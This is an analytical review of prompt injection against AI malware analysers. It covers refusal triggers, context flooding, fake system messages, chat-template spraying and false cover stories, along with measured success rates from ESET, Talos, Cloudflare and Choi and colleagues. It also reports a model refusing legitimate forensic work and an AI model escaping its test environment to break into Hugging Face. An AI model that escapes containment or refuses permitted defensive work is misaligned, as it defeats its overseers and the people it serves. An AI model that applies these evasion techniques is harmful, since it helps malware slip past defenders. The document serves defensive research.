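By the end of August 2026, a state-linked group had also tried a refusal trigger. The security company ESET found it in a VBScript file that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program used only by this group to bring in further malware. The trigger is a comment in which the attackers pretend to want help with a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

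Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports that the group usually attacks transport and energy organisations. Researchers have seen it break into networks and pass confirmed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already described the chain of infection in July.

The comment ESET reported has no function in the program and its subject has nothing to do with the attack, so it is hard to explain except as an attempt to interfere with a model. ESET does not report that any analyser refused the script or that the attack succeeded because of the comment, and it publishes no replay test. JFrog's results don't show whether the comment would work, because the npm file opened with a long imitation of classified documents, while the VBScript comment is a crude request that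 a guardrail might recognise as part of a file under analysis.

ESET infers that UAC-0099 was planning for the possibility that the target's defences included an AI system. The group does seem to think about analysts in general, since its malware in other recent attacks checked for IDA and Wireshark, tools for taking software apart and inspecting network traffic. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of what the group knew about this particular target. UAC-0099 may equally have been thinking of the security companies that would receive the script later.

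### Filling the context window

ESET also describes an npm package whose main JavaScript file contained the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, followed by a malicious script. Chatbots have a reputation for overusing that phrase, so the package's author may have chosen it as a joke. ESET credits the discovery to other researchers without naming them or the package. It gives no results from any analyser, so the case shows only that somebody tried context flooding in a real package.

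The phrase takes up about five tokens, so 20,000 copies would come to roughly 100,000 tokens and 90,000 copies to roughly 450,000. That could fill the window of a smaller model, but it would fit into Gemini's million tokens. An attacker can add more copies, but this makes the file larger and odd-looking to a person, and ordinary software can easily detect repeated text on this scale.

The effect of padding malware with filler depends on how the analyser handles long files. If it sends the whole file, the provider may reject the request as too long, which leaves the analyser without a verdict, just as a refusal does. If it first cuts the file to a fixed length, the model may receive only the filler and accurately report that it contains nothing malicious. The second result is worse for the defender, because the log shows a completed analysis with a clean verdict and there is no refusal or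 error to investigate.

ESET lists other ways attackers could exploit such limits, but does not report that anyone has used them. An attacker might structure a file awkwardly so that the analyser parses only part of it, disguise malicious code as confidential data, or invent a file format that only the attacker's tools can read. They could also steer an AI agent towards an action that requires human approval, and use the waiting time.

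### Gaslight

The attackers behind macOS.Gaslight, a backdoor for Apple computers, tried to stall the analysis with false information about the analyser. The backdoor lets its operator run commands on the infected machine through Telegram, and it can collect browser data, command histories and a copy of the file where macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

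The program contains 3,500 bytes of text divided into 38 fake system messages. Some are false errors about an expired login token, a lack of memory or disk space, and repeated failed operations. Others are false warnings about security flaws and suspicious code. The attackers surrounded the messages with markers like those that analysis software uses to separate a sample's contents from its own instructions. A model that treated the messages as real might respond as if its session had failed and abandon the job, cut it short or refuse to continue.

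This attack relies on the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Unlike a refusal trigger, it needs no forbidden subject. It also differs from a cover story, because the fake messages don't offer an innocent reason for what the program does. They would be most plausible to an agent that runs tools over many steps and regularly sees real errors. An analyser that makes a single call to a model has no long session to abandon, although the messages might still distract it.

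SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the messages on any model, so their effect is unknown. VirusTotal's static antivirus engines still hadn't flagged the sample about a month after its upload on 22 May, but these engines don't follow instructions in text, so this isn't evidence that the messages worked. Apple's built-in protection did detect the file, but only by its hash.

SentinelLABS thinks the number of fake error messages sets Gaslight apart from earlier cases, which used a single block of text. Repeating them could make them more convincing to a model. It also gives defenders more to search for, since a legitimate program has little reason to contain dozens of error messages about someone else's analysis session.

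### Who should control the guardrails

In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* argued that security teams should decide for themselves what their models may refuse. The title refers to the time defenders lose when a guardrail meant to protect the public blocks legitimate work, such as unscrambling malware or explaining an exploit. Attackers avoid this delay by choosing a model with few restrictions, or by removing the safety training from a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public.

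Talos's main example is an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test escaped its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused, and the company had to switch to an open-weight one, GLM-5.2. According to Talos, this delayed the response. The cloud model had refused a legitimate request for forensic help, and no attacker had planted a refusal trigger. This suggests that guardrails can obstruct defenders even when nobody is exploiting them.

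There are good reasons to keep guardrails under the provider's control. An explanation of how a piece of malware works can help an analyst or a criminal who wants to improve it, and the provider often can't tell which of them is asking. Cohen accepts that refusing is usually right in a public chatbot, where the person asking could be anyone. Providers can't simply trust people who say they are defenders, because attackers say it too. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports Talos's own finding that models often complied when attackers just claimed to have permission.

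Providers can instead check who the user is. Zeltser advises analysts who meet refusals to join the provider's programme for researchers, among other steps. Such a programme could help in a case like Hugging Face's, where the forbidden subject was hacking itself. It might not help with the Hades files or GuardBreaker, which contain text about nuclear or biological weapons, because a provider could reasonably let a verified malware analyst ask about malware and still block anything that resembles a request for a weapon. To avoid blocking these files, the guardrail would have to recognise that the text is part of a file submitted for inspection. Gemini's chatbot analysed JFrog's sample, so a provider can evidently let such a file through in at least one of its products.

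In a newsletter by the same author, Cisco Talos proposes keeping safeguards but moving them from the model into the software that the security team runs around it. The team could then adjust them to the threats it faces and, with authorisation, temporarily lift particular ones. Teams could host a model on their own hardware, which requires money and scarce expertise, or rent capacity from a company that adds no refusals of its own, though such capacity is often in short supply. Talos also suggests that organisations in the same industry share an unrestricted model, but they would have to agree on rules for it and might all need it during the same attack.

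Much of the disagreement is about how far guardrails on commercial models still hinder attackers. Talos argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so the restrictions now burden defenders without slowing attackers much. But it also says that the newest commercial models have tighter guardrails because they are better at hacking. If they are also better at it than open models, lifting the restrictions for everyone would help attackers too. That is an argument for verified access or for giving security teams separate models, and Talos's practical proposals mostly involve separate models.

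The proposal that needs the fewest resources is a fallback, in which software detects a refusal and sends the file to a smaller, unrestricted model. JFrog's test gives this some support, since the local Qwen model read the file that Claude's guardrails had blocked. Talos warns that the two models may interpret the same prompt differently. An attacker could exploit this by adding a refusal trigger, so that the weaker model reads the file, and a false explanation that the stronger model would have rejected.

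## How common such samples are and how often they work

Fetterman's October 2026 article for Cisco Talos, which traces FRUITSHELL's copied comment, reports 84 distinct samples containing instructions written to influence automated analysis. The samples were collected from January 2025 to July 2026. When Talos tested such techniques, the most effective one gave the attacker a favourable outcome in about 35 percent of runs.

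### Talos's 84 samples

The 84 samples belong to four malware families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Fetterman found that malware authors both copied known techniques and developed simple ones into more advanced forms. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter from the same day, describes techniques ranging from a simple comment that tells the model to ignore the file to advanced "template spraying", which targets specific language models.

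The name probably refers to chat templates, the markers that show a model where the operator's instructions, the user's message and the output of tools begin. These markers differ between models, so an author who doesn't know which model will read a file could include imitations of several sets. Gaslight similarly contains imitations of the separators that analysis software puts around a sample. The markers may matter less than attackers hope, since Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, even when the markers contradict it.

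According to Cadieux, MANTLEMAZE tries to mislead language models and also abuses vulnerable drivers to disable endpoint detection and response software, which watches a computer for signs of an attack. A driver can run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so malware that exploits a flawed one can switch off security programs that would otherwise be protected from it. Text aimed at a language model might get the file past an initial check, and the malware would then use the driver to disable the software that could catch it once it runs. A feature-based detector can also look for the driver, regardless of what the text says.

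Eighty-four samples in nineteen months is very few. At more than two million uploads a day, VirusTotal would have received over a billion files in that time. But 84 is a minimum. Unless Talos tracks them under other names, Skynet, the Hades files and Gaslight all fall outside the four families. The search method also makes a family with many variants easier to collect than a single file with unusual wording. According to Fetterman, the CAIRN toolkit can connect samples that share a submitter, web domain or import hash, a value computed from the list of functions that a program borrows from other software.

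### What the 35 percent leaves open

Cadieux's newsletter applies the 35 percent figure to the techniques in general, but it summarises an article by Fetterman that gives the figure only for the best ones. The article's narrower wording is therefore safer, and it would mean that the average over all the techniques is lower than 35 percent.

Readers would need to know which models Talos tested, with what prompts, how many times, and what it counted as a favourable outcome to compare the figure with other studies. In the invented example of 40 files, changing only the definition of success raised the rate from 25 to 50 percent. The number of runs matters because Talos singles out its best techniques. If the best one worked in 7 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from under 20 to over 55 percent, and it might have ranked first by luck. Luck would have much less effect on a result of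 700 successes in 2,000 runs.

The same percentage could also mean either that every model falls for the text about a third of the time or that a third of the models fall for it almost every time. In the second case, an operator's risk would depend almost entirely on which model it used. JFrog's replay test, in which one file blocked Claude on every route and ChatGPT on none, suggests that such sharp differences between models are realistic, at least for refusals.

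Some of the 35 percent might also be malware that the models would have missed even without added text. Talos's use of the word "steered" to describe its result suggests that it accounted for this, but the percentage alone doesn't show how.

### Cloudflare's test with a baseline

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an experiment that did test the models without any added text. Cloudflare runs small programs called Workers for its customers and audits them for abuse, partly with language models. In March 2026, while investigating a surge of scripts for VPN and proxy traffic, its researchers found one with thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers. The notices, written in several languages including Croatian, Estonian and Latvian, described the code as legitimate and harmless.

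The researchers took 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, scattered between 1 and 1,000 such comments through each, and had seven unnamed models judge the results. Without the comments, the models detected 67.3 percent of the scripts. The share they missed, about a third, is close to Talos's figure for the best attacks.

Adding 20 comments lowered detection on two models, left it unchanged on one and raised it on four. The largest drop, from 90 to 67 percent, was on one of the cheaper models. Average detection across the seven models fell only from about 68 to 67 percent, which obscures the attacker's large gain on that one model. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models caught more scripts than they did without comments. Cloudflare attributes this to the repetition, which most models began to flag as a sign of fraud.

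Cloudflare emphasises that detection fell to 53.3 percent when the comments made up less than 1 percent of the file, but was about 98 percent or higher when they made up more than a quarter. This comparison mixes the effect of the comments with that of file size. Twenty comments make up a smaller share of a larger script, and the models missed most of the largest scripts anyway.

| Size of script | Scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 20 comments |
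|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Within each size group, the comments changed detection by about seven points at most, and that was in a group of only three scripts. Script size affected detection far more. Many large scripts contained big, legitimate libraries, and the models overlooked the malicious part even when the whole file fitted in the context window. Cloudflare also concludes that hiding malicious code among harmless code works better than making false claims about it.

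The figures by share of comments, including the 98 percent, exclude answers in the wrong format. With 1,000 comments, two of the most capable models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer.

### Can defenders always find the text?

If Fetterman is right that defenders can always detect text meant for a model, a thorough search should find nearly every file in a collection that contains such text. This requires the text to be readable where the defender searches, and the search to distinguish it from ordinary sentences in software.

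Encoded text can fail the readability requirement. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025), a study of AI agents in general, reports that encoded instructions can get past conventional input filters. Agents that analyse malware often have to decode it. ESET's *GuardBreaker* mentions agents that call unpackers and deobfuscators, and Check Point Research has applied generative AI to XLoader, a malware family whose developers protect it with several layers of encryption. A defender can catch a message inside such a layer by searching again after each decoding step, just before the text reaches the model. That wouldn't help if the model decoded the text itself, because the readable version would first appear in the model's output.

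Encoding also has a drawback for the attacker. An analyser that only extracts strings and makes a single call to a model might fail to decode the message, so it would mainly reach analysers that can.

A program can also assemble the message only while it runs. The message would then be missing from the file, so an analyser that doesn't run the program wouldn't read it. The message could still reach a model that reads records of the program's behaviour, but CAIRN's filters already search such records. Talos's argument mostly holds here, because the defender can search whatever data the model is about to read.

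Text worded like ordinary documentation is much harder to deal with. Cadieux advises security teams to flag imperative language addressed to analysis systems. An attacker can avoid this check by writing, for example, a comment that describes a password stealer as a backup tool. A defender could find the comment, but its wording wouldn't reveal that it was false. Because developers routinely describe their programs in comments, a rule broad enough to flag it would also flag a great many harmless files.

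Talos's claim is therefore much better supported for instructions to an analyser, which Talos set out to collect, than for misleading text in general. Text like Choi and colleagues' cover story is the hardest to search for and may also work best, since the cover story changed far more verdicts than their override text did.

### Unit 42's count

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) measures how much AI-linked malware reaches organisations. The researchers collected 405 samples from VirusTotal, published research and Palo Alto Networks' analysis service, then looked for them in the company's records. Twelve, or 3 percent, had appeared on customers' machines, and the company's software raised alerts for all 12.

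The count covers all malware linked to AI, not only samples that address analysers. A sample qualified if AI was part of how it worked, how it reached victims or how it was branded, so even a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename could count. Most of the 12 are builds of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think was written partly with a language model. Unit 42 mentions seven builds in its text but lists eight, which makes the total 12. The other four are a fake recipe application, a backdoor disguised as a Dropbox installer, a program that steals information and a file posing as part of a security product. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as containing text for an analyser, so the 3 percent can't be used to estimate how common such text is.

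The records are also old. The ones for customers' machines cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they end in the month Skynet appeared on VirusTotal and a year before the Hades wave.

Unit 42 concludes that the AI component "does not evade detection". This is unsurprising for FunkSec, because ransomware has to encrypt files whether a person or a model wrote its code. Unit 42 credits the detections to sandboxes, behavioural analysis and checks of properties such as signatures and entropy, so its conclusion doesn't show whether a language-model analyser would resist text written to manipulate it.

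The 3 percent probably also understates how much of this malware attackers used. Unit 42 describes its dataset as 405 unique hashes. If it searched for those exact hashes, it would have missed any program rebuilt for another victim. The figure also leaves out customers of other security companies. Even a few samples can affect many people, and the fake recipe application alone appeared at more than 50 organisations.

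### Tests, searches and missing successes

Researchers and testers produced much of what Unit 42 collected. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody can recover the money. Other samples came from organisations that were testing their own defences and uploaded the same file several times in quick succession, often during business hours. Attempts to mislead analysers can have similar origins, as with FRUITSHELL and perhaps Skynet. Some of Talos's 84 samples could also be tests, and their upload patterns would help to identify them.

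Counting samples can also exaggerate the number of people involved. Within six days, FunkSec's developer compiled all the builds that Unit 42 found. A similar burst of work could account for many of the 84 samples, so they might come from only a few authors.

The growing number of reports in 2026 may partly reflect more searching by security companies such as Koi and Talos. Attackers may well be using these techniques more often, but the number of published cases is a poor measure of any increase.

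A successful evasion may leave no record. Suppose 100 malicious files with embedded text reach a company's analyser, which stops 65 and passes 35. If the company investigates only the files it stopped, it will record 65 failed attempts and no successes. Talos partly avoids this problem because its search doesn't depend on an analyser's verdict. But someone has to submit the file to a collection that Talos can search, and a company has less reason to submit a file that its own analyser has cleared.

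The least biased method would be to have people examine a random sample of all the files an analyser had read, including those it had cleared. This is impractical because the text is so rare. Even if there were ten times as many such files as Talos found, a random sample of a million VirusTotal uploads would contain fewer than one of them on average.

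## Experiments with false cover stories in compiled malware

Searches of malware collections mostly find instructions, so they reveal little about cover stories. Choi and colleagues tested cover stories directly in a study published in September 2026. They added short text, which was never executed, that presented each malicious program as a legitimate security product.

### The design

The researchers took 50 Windows and 40 Linux programs from MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware, and fixed both sets before the test. The same evidence builder processed the original and altered files. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then judged the evidence with their reasoning modes switched on. Each model judged each file once.

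The simulated attacker could alter a finished program but could not see the analyser's prompt or settings. The researchers also chose the text in advance, so they could not improve it for each file after seeing the model's answer. A real attacker with access to an analyser could try several versions and keep one that passed.

The Windows results for all three models cover the 35 programs that Gemini had labelled malicious beforehand. Choi and colleagues did not run the altered programs to confirm that the malware still worked. They assumed it did because they had not changed the executable code or the list of imported functions. This assumption is reasonable for most programs, but a program that checks its own file for changes might stop working.

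### Why an explanation can work where an order fails

A program that can record keystrokes, capture the screen and start with the computer looks like spyware, but a security agent might do the same. If other text in the file presents the program as a security agent testing itself, a language model can report every suspicious function accurately and still conclude that the file is safe. Unlike an order to call the file clean, this cover story gives the model a harmless explanation for the keystroke recording.

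Fetterman advises defenders to build analysis tools so that text inside a sample "is always treated as evidence, never as instruction." This helps against embedded instructions, but a false cover story can still work if the model treats it as evidence. The model also has to treat the text as an unverified claim by whoever made the file.

In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) found a similar difference outside malware analysis. They added false criteria to the material a model was judging, such as a claim that only emails with active links count as spam. The model kept doing its assigned task but applied the wrong standard. In a test on toxic comments with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, false criteria changed 89.9 percent of previously correct labels, and 85.4 percent when the operator's prompt included a defensive instruction. That instruction reduced the success rate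 of an attack combining several well-known ways of overriding instructions from 55.2 to 7.5 percent.

But one attack that gradually steered the model to a new task succeeded every time, with or without the defensive instruction. So orders can work, at least on a small model, if the attacker introduces them skilfully enough. False criteria also differ somewhat from a cover story, because they change the standard for judging an item rather than the apparent facts about it.

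### Results on Windows programs

The cover story changed Gemini's verdict from malicious to benign on 30 of the 35 Windows programs. Neither of the other models labeled any altered program benign, but both often gave a label less severe than malicious. The counts below follow from the percentages and average severity changes that Choi and colleagues report.

| Files | Model | Benign | Unknown | Suspicious | Malicious |
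|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Windows | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 35 Windows | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| 35 Windows | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 40 Linux | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| 40 Linux | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 39 |
| 40 Linux | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 37 |

When the same model analyzed the same files, direct orders never changed a verdict to benign, and the difference from the cover story is far too large to be chance. However, the paper covers the test of direct orders in only a sentence or two, without giving their wording, the number of verdicts that changed to suspicious, or results for the same test on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude. The result shows that this cover story worked better than those particular orders on Gemini, but not that direct orders are ineffective in general.

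Claude's explanations suggest how a model can resist false cover stories. When it kept the malicious verdict, it often treated the story as suspicious, on the grounds that real products rarely contain text justifying their behaviour to reverse engineers. It also compared the program's imported functions with those the claimed product would need. Gemini usually accepted the story despite having the same evidence.

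The study included no harmless programs, so it can't show whether the resistance of Claude and GPT-5.5 Pro to false cover stories comes with more false alarms. A real security agent also contains text describing itself as a security agent, so a model that treats all such text as suspicious might flag the agent as malware. An operator would want to know how often that happens before choosing a model based on these results.

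### Correcting the figure for GPT-5.5 Pro

Choi and colleagues report downgrade rates of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 Pro (25 of 35 files) and 42.9 percent for Claude (15 of 35), counting every file the model labelled less than malicious after the attack. But the files were included based on Gemini's verdicts, so some of these may not be real downgrades.

The paper's confidence data include nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro labelled suspicious both before and after the attack. If all nine are among the 35, the published rate counts them as downgrades even though their verdict did not change. Without them, at most 16 of the remaining 26 files, or 62 percent, would have been downgraded. The number that went from malicious to a weaker verdict could be lower, because GPT-5.5 Pro may have changed some of the 16 from suspicious to unknown.

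The nine files may not all belong to the 35. The same data include one file that Gemini labelled suspicious both times, which must come from outside the 35 because Gemini first called all of those malicious. The nine could also include outside files. If none of them belonged to the 35, the upper limit would return to 25 of 35. The data therefore support only an upper limit somewhere between 62 and 71 percent.

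The same correction hardly changes Claude's result. Claude rated only one file suspicious both times, and removing it would leave at most 14 downgrades among 34 files, or 41 percent. The correction narrows the gap between the two models but doesn't eliminate it.

### How well the story fits the program

In a separate test on Gemini, the researchers compared three cover stories on the same 35 files. The stories presented the program as an academic sample, a tool for authorised penetration testing, or the self-test of an endpoint security product.

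| Story | Changed to benign | Any downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Academic sample | 14 (40.0%) | 24 (68.6%) |
| Penetration test | 18 (51.4%) | 21 (60.0%) |
| Security product testing itself | 29 (82.9%) | 30 (85.7%) |

The academic story includes a claim of good intentions but no reason for the program to capture the screen. The penetration-testing story provides a reason to want an invasive program, as long as the model treats the test as authorised. The security-product story gives the invasive functions an ordinary purpose. Its lead of 11 files over the penetration-testing story is good evidence that the explanation matters, not just the presence of reassuring text.

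The order of the two weaker stories is less certain. The penetration-testing story led Gemini to only four more benign verdicts than the academic story did, and the academic story produced more downgrades overall, many of them to suspicious.

The version in the main experiment also adjusted other details of each file to match the security-product story. It changed 30 verdicts to benign, one more than the story did alone. So the story accounts for nearly all of the effect on Gemini, and an operator can't rely on the attacker getting those details wrong.

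A poor fit between the cover story and the programs may also explain the weaker results on Linux. Many of the Windows programs had functions that a security product might also have. The Linux programs looked more like botnet software for routers and other small devices, with traits such as code for MIPS processors and downloads of further files over a very basic transfer protocol. Choi and colleagues adapted the story to a Linux security product, but such a product is less likely to have these traits.

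This explanation agrees with the comparison of the three stories, but the Linux test doesn't isolate it because the file format, the malware and the wording of the story all changed together. A better test would give the same Linux programs a story that suited them, such as one about software for managing routers, and check whether the success rate rose. Until someone does this, GPT-5.5 Pro's and Claude's strong results on Linux may be due more to a poorly matched story than to the models themselves.

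The Windows and Linux percentages are also not quite comparable. The Linux percentages are out of all 40 files, and the paper doesn't report how many of those each model had labelled malicious before the attack. It describes Gemini's 16 benign verdicts as changes from malicious, but if Gemini had already labelled some of those files benign, the attack would not account for the full 40 percent.

### Loss of confidence

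An attack can lower a model's confidence without changing its verdict. On the ten files that GPT-5.5 Pro labeled malicious both before and after the attack, its stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on a 0-to-1 scale. Claude's fell by 0.019 on 20 such files, and both drops were statistically significant. Gemini's confidence did not change on the four files it still labeled malicious, so the story either reversed its verdict almost completely or had no visible effect.

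How much a drop this size matters depends on how the operator uses the confidence score. Suppose a company automatically isolates a file only if the model labels it malicious with at least 0.9 confidence. A drop of 0.074 would lower a file's score from 0.95 to about 0.88. The model would still label the file malicious, but the file would wait for an analyst instead of being isolated automatically. Claude's average drop would leave the same file above the threshold.

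GPT-5.5 Pro's confidence also fell by 0.068 on the nine files it called suspicious both times. This drop does not clearly help the attacker, as lower confidence in a malicious verdict would, because the model could be closer to calling the files either benign or malicious.

The drops are consistent in direction, so random variation is unlikely to explain them. However, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude were not tested on files with neutral text added, so the drop might partly be a reaction to any unusual addition. On Gemini, the three stories produced very different results, which largely rules out that explanation for the changed verdicts.

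### Small samples and single runs

If the 35 Windows files were a random sample, 30 benign flips would be consistent with a true rate from about 71 to 94 percent. Zero flips would be consistent with a rate as high as about 10 percent, so Claude and GPT-5.5 Pro might still pass one altered program in every ten or twenty. That could matter a great deal to a company that scans thousands of files a day. But MalwareBazaar is not a random sample of the malware a company receives, and the paper doesn't say whether some of the files are close variants of each other. If they are, the 35 results contain less information than 35 independent ones.

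A model can also give different verdicts on the same unaltered file. *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a later paper by the study's lead author on a different analyser, had three models judge 15 malicious Windows programs ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same label all ten times for 13 of the programs, GLM-5.2 for six and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for five. Across the harmless and malicious programs together, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were much more consistent about whether to raise any alert than about the exact label, so much of their variation was between the labels "malicious" and "suspicious".

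Nearly all of the downgrades on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude were this same kind of change. When a file's first verdict is malicious, the second can only match it or be lower, so any chance change looks like success for the attacker. Nobody has published comparable repeat runs for these two models, and their verdicts may vary less between runs than those of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Running the unaltered files a second time would have shown how many downgrades to expect without an attack. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for Gemini's 30 changes all the way to benign.

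The researchers repeated the attack on Gemini as the comparison for a test of a defensive prompt. This time Gemini classified 29 of the 35 files as benign, and it downgraded 31 to some degree, the same number as before. The overall effect on Gemini is evidently stable between runs, even if some individual verdicts change.

### Related experiments

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models than those tested, and nobody seems to have published results for the same attack on them. A newer model might recognise the false story more often, as Claude did, but it is unclear from the results whether Claude resisted because it was more capable or because it was trained against this kind of deception.

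The closest follow-up found a far smaller effect. Choi added benign-looking material to evidence already extracted from 91 malicious programs, then gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2. When the models chose the label directly, the share of malicious programs that raised an alert fell by 4.4 percentage points. Even if one model accounted for the entire drop, its own alert rate would have fallen by only about 13 points.

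Several factors could account for the difference. The paper doesn't describe the added material as a story that explains the program's behaviour, and such an explanation had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt also marked text from the file as untrusted. A suspicious verdict still counted as an alert, so the figure leaves out any files that moved only from malicious to suspicious. The experiment shows that adding reassuring material to a file doesn't always have a large effect, but it neither confirms nor refutes the result for a well-fitted cover story.

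In the same paper, text resembling instructions did not reduce alerts when the models chose the label directly. Results varied by model when each model instead listed a program's apparent behaviours and a fixed formula turned the list into a verdict. In this second arrangement, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped flagging 28 of 44 malicious programs after Choi added the text, while Gemma4-31B stopped flagging 5 of 75 and GLM-5.2 none of 64. Some of Gemini's losses may be due to chance, since its verdicts in this arrangement also varied without an attack, but the difference from the other two models is large.

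Orders also succeeded in harmless Linux programs. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) planted text in 20 programs to make an analysis assistant propose an unsafe action. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed it in 35 of 40 cases when the prompt mixed the program's text with other context, and in none of the 40 cases with clean versions. When the prompt presented the text only as data, they proposed it in 15 cases. In a later test on 16 other programs with working analysis tools, neither model proposed the planted action in any of 32 sessions.

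These results don't contradict the failure of direct orders on Gemini, because proposing an action is different from declaring malware safe. An assistant has to choose some next step, and the file may contain little evidence against the one the attacker suggests. But everything suspicious in the program is evidence against calling it clean. An attacker can also search for more effective orders. Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate texts, to find strings that made an agent misinterpret compiled programs. Choi and colleagues did not allow this kind of search for their orders or their cover story.

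Santos-Grueiro also found that one false claim by an attacker can look like three separate findings when three analysis tools each report the same planted text. In tests on 16 programs, a rule that counted supporting records accepted a false claim in all 32 reports that combined the tools, but in none of the 48 single-tool reports on eight of those programs. The false claims attributed dangerous abilities to harmless programs, so the mistake here was a false alarm. A cover story could seem better supported in the same way if several tools extracted it and the analyser counted each copy as independent support.

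## Experiments with obfuscated code and misleading comments

Choi and colleagues left their malware's code unchanged and added a false description of it. An attacker can also rewrite the code or, if the model reads source code, add comments claiming that it is safe. Most experiments on these two methods test how well models find vulnerabilities rather than malware. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw, usually accidental, in a program that normally has an honest purpose, whereas malware is harmful by design. Results on vulnerabilities therefore apply only partly to malware.

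### What a model relies on when it reads code

Names, layout and comments usually have no effect on what a program does, but they help people understand it. Language models learned from code that people wrote for each other, so they use the same clues. The Python function below calculates the price of an order, with a 10 percent discount for ten or more items.

```
def total_price(price, quantity):
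    total = price * quantity
    if quantity >= 10:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

Renaming replaces the meaningful names with meaningless ones:

```
def f1(a, b):
    c = a * b
    if b >= 10:
        c = c * 0.9
    return c
```

Control-flow flattening then breaks the function into steps and puts them in a loop, where a number (here `s`) determines which step runs next:

```
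def f1(a, b):
    s = 0
    while True:
        if s == 0:
            c = a * b
            s = 1 if b >= 10 else 2
        elif s == 1:
            c = c * 0.9
            s = 2
        else:
            return c
```

All three versions return 180 for a price of 20 and a quantity of 10. In the first, the names and a familiar pattern make it almost obvious that the code applies a bulk discount. A reader of the second has to infer this from the arithmetic, and a reader of the third also has to track `s` to work out the order of the steps.

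According to *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), models that look for flaws in code depend heavily on regularities such as descriptive names and do not trace the program's execution. The name `isAdmin`, for example, suggests that code controls access, so a missing check there would be serious. If an attacker removes the name, the model may overlook the missing check. But a function's name may also wrongly suggest that it cleans its input, in which case a model might judge the function more accurately without the name.

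### Obfuscation by a compiler

In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) tested language models on 40 C functions, 20 vulnerable and 20 safe, from a public collection called Devign. They present the experiment as a test of malware detection, although none of the functions was malware. They obfuscated the functions with a modified compiler and gave them to the models as readable text in an intermediate form between C and machine code.

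The compiler could apply four transformations: control-flow flattening; bogus control flow, which adds branches that never run; instruction substitution, which replaces a simple operation with a longer equivalent; and basic-block splitting, which cuts a straight run of instructions into pieces joined by jumps. Böke and Torka report only one combined result for the obfuscated code, so their figures don't show which transformation had the most effect. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

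| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Vulnerable functions caught, out of 20 | Safe functions cleared, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 52.5% | 17, then 16 | 15, then 5 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 67.5% | 57.5% | 15, then 16 | 12, then 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 14, then 18 | 12, then 6 |

In Böke and Torka's experiments, obfuscation reduced the number of vulnerable functions missed across the three models from 14 to 10 and doubled the number of false alarms from 21 to 42. These figures contradict their conclusion that obfuscation led the models to pass vulnerable functions as safe. An attacker trying to hide a flaw would have gained nothing on average, although an operator might start to ignore an analyser that flags most safe code.

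The prompt may have caused some of the extra suspicion, because it described the altered functions, but not the originals, as "obfuscated". That word alone could bias a model toward finding a problem. The smaller changes for Gemini and Claude are also less certain than the large one for GPT-4o, because there were only 20 safe functions.

### Transformations that hide a flaw and transformations that expose it

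Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 565 vulnerable files written in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. They covered 19 obfuscation techniques and counted a detection only if the model named the right kind of flaw.

Virtualisation hid flaws best, with an attack success rate of about 80 percent on C and C++. It translates a program into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them, so the original logic no longer appears as ordinary code. Mixing languages, for instance by moving part of a program into assembly code, had a success rate of about 75 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, the effect depended heavily on the language of the original file.

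| Version of the code | Solidity | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 29% | 24% |
| Comments deleted | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Names replaced | 75% | 24% | 18% |
| Part moved to another language | 80% | 16% | 7% |
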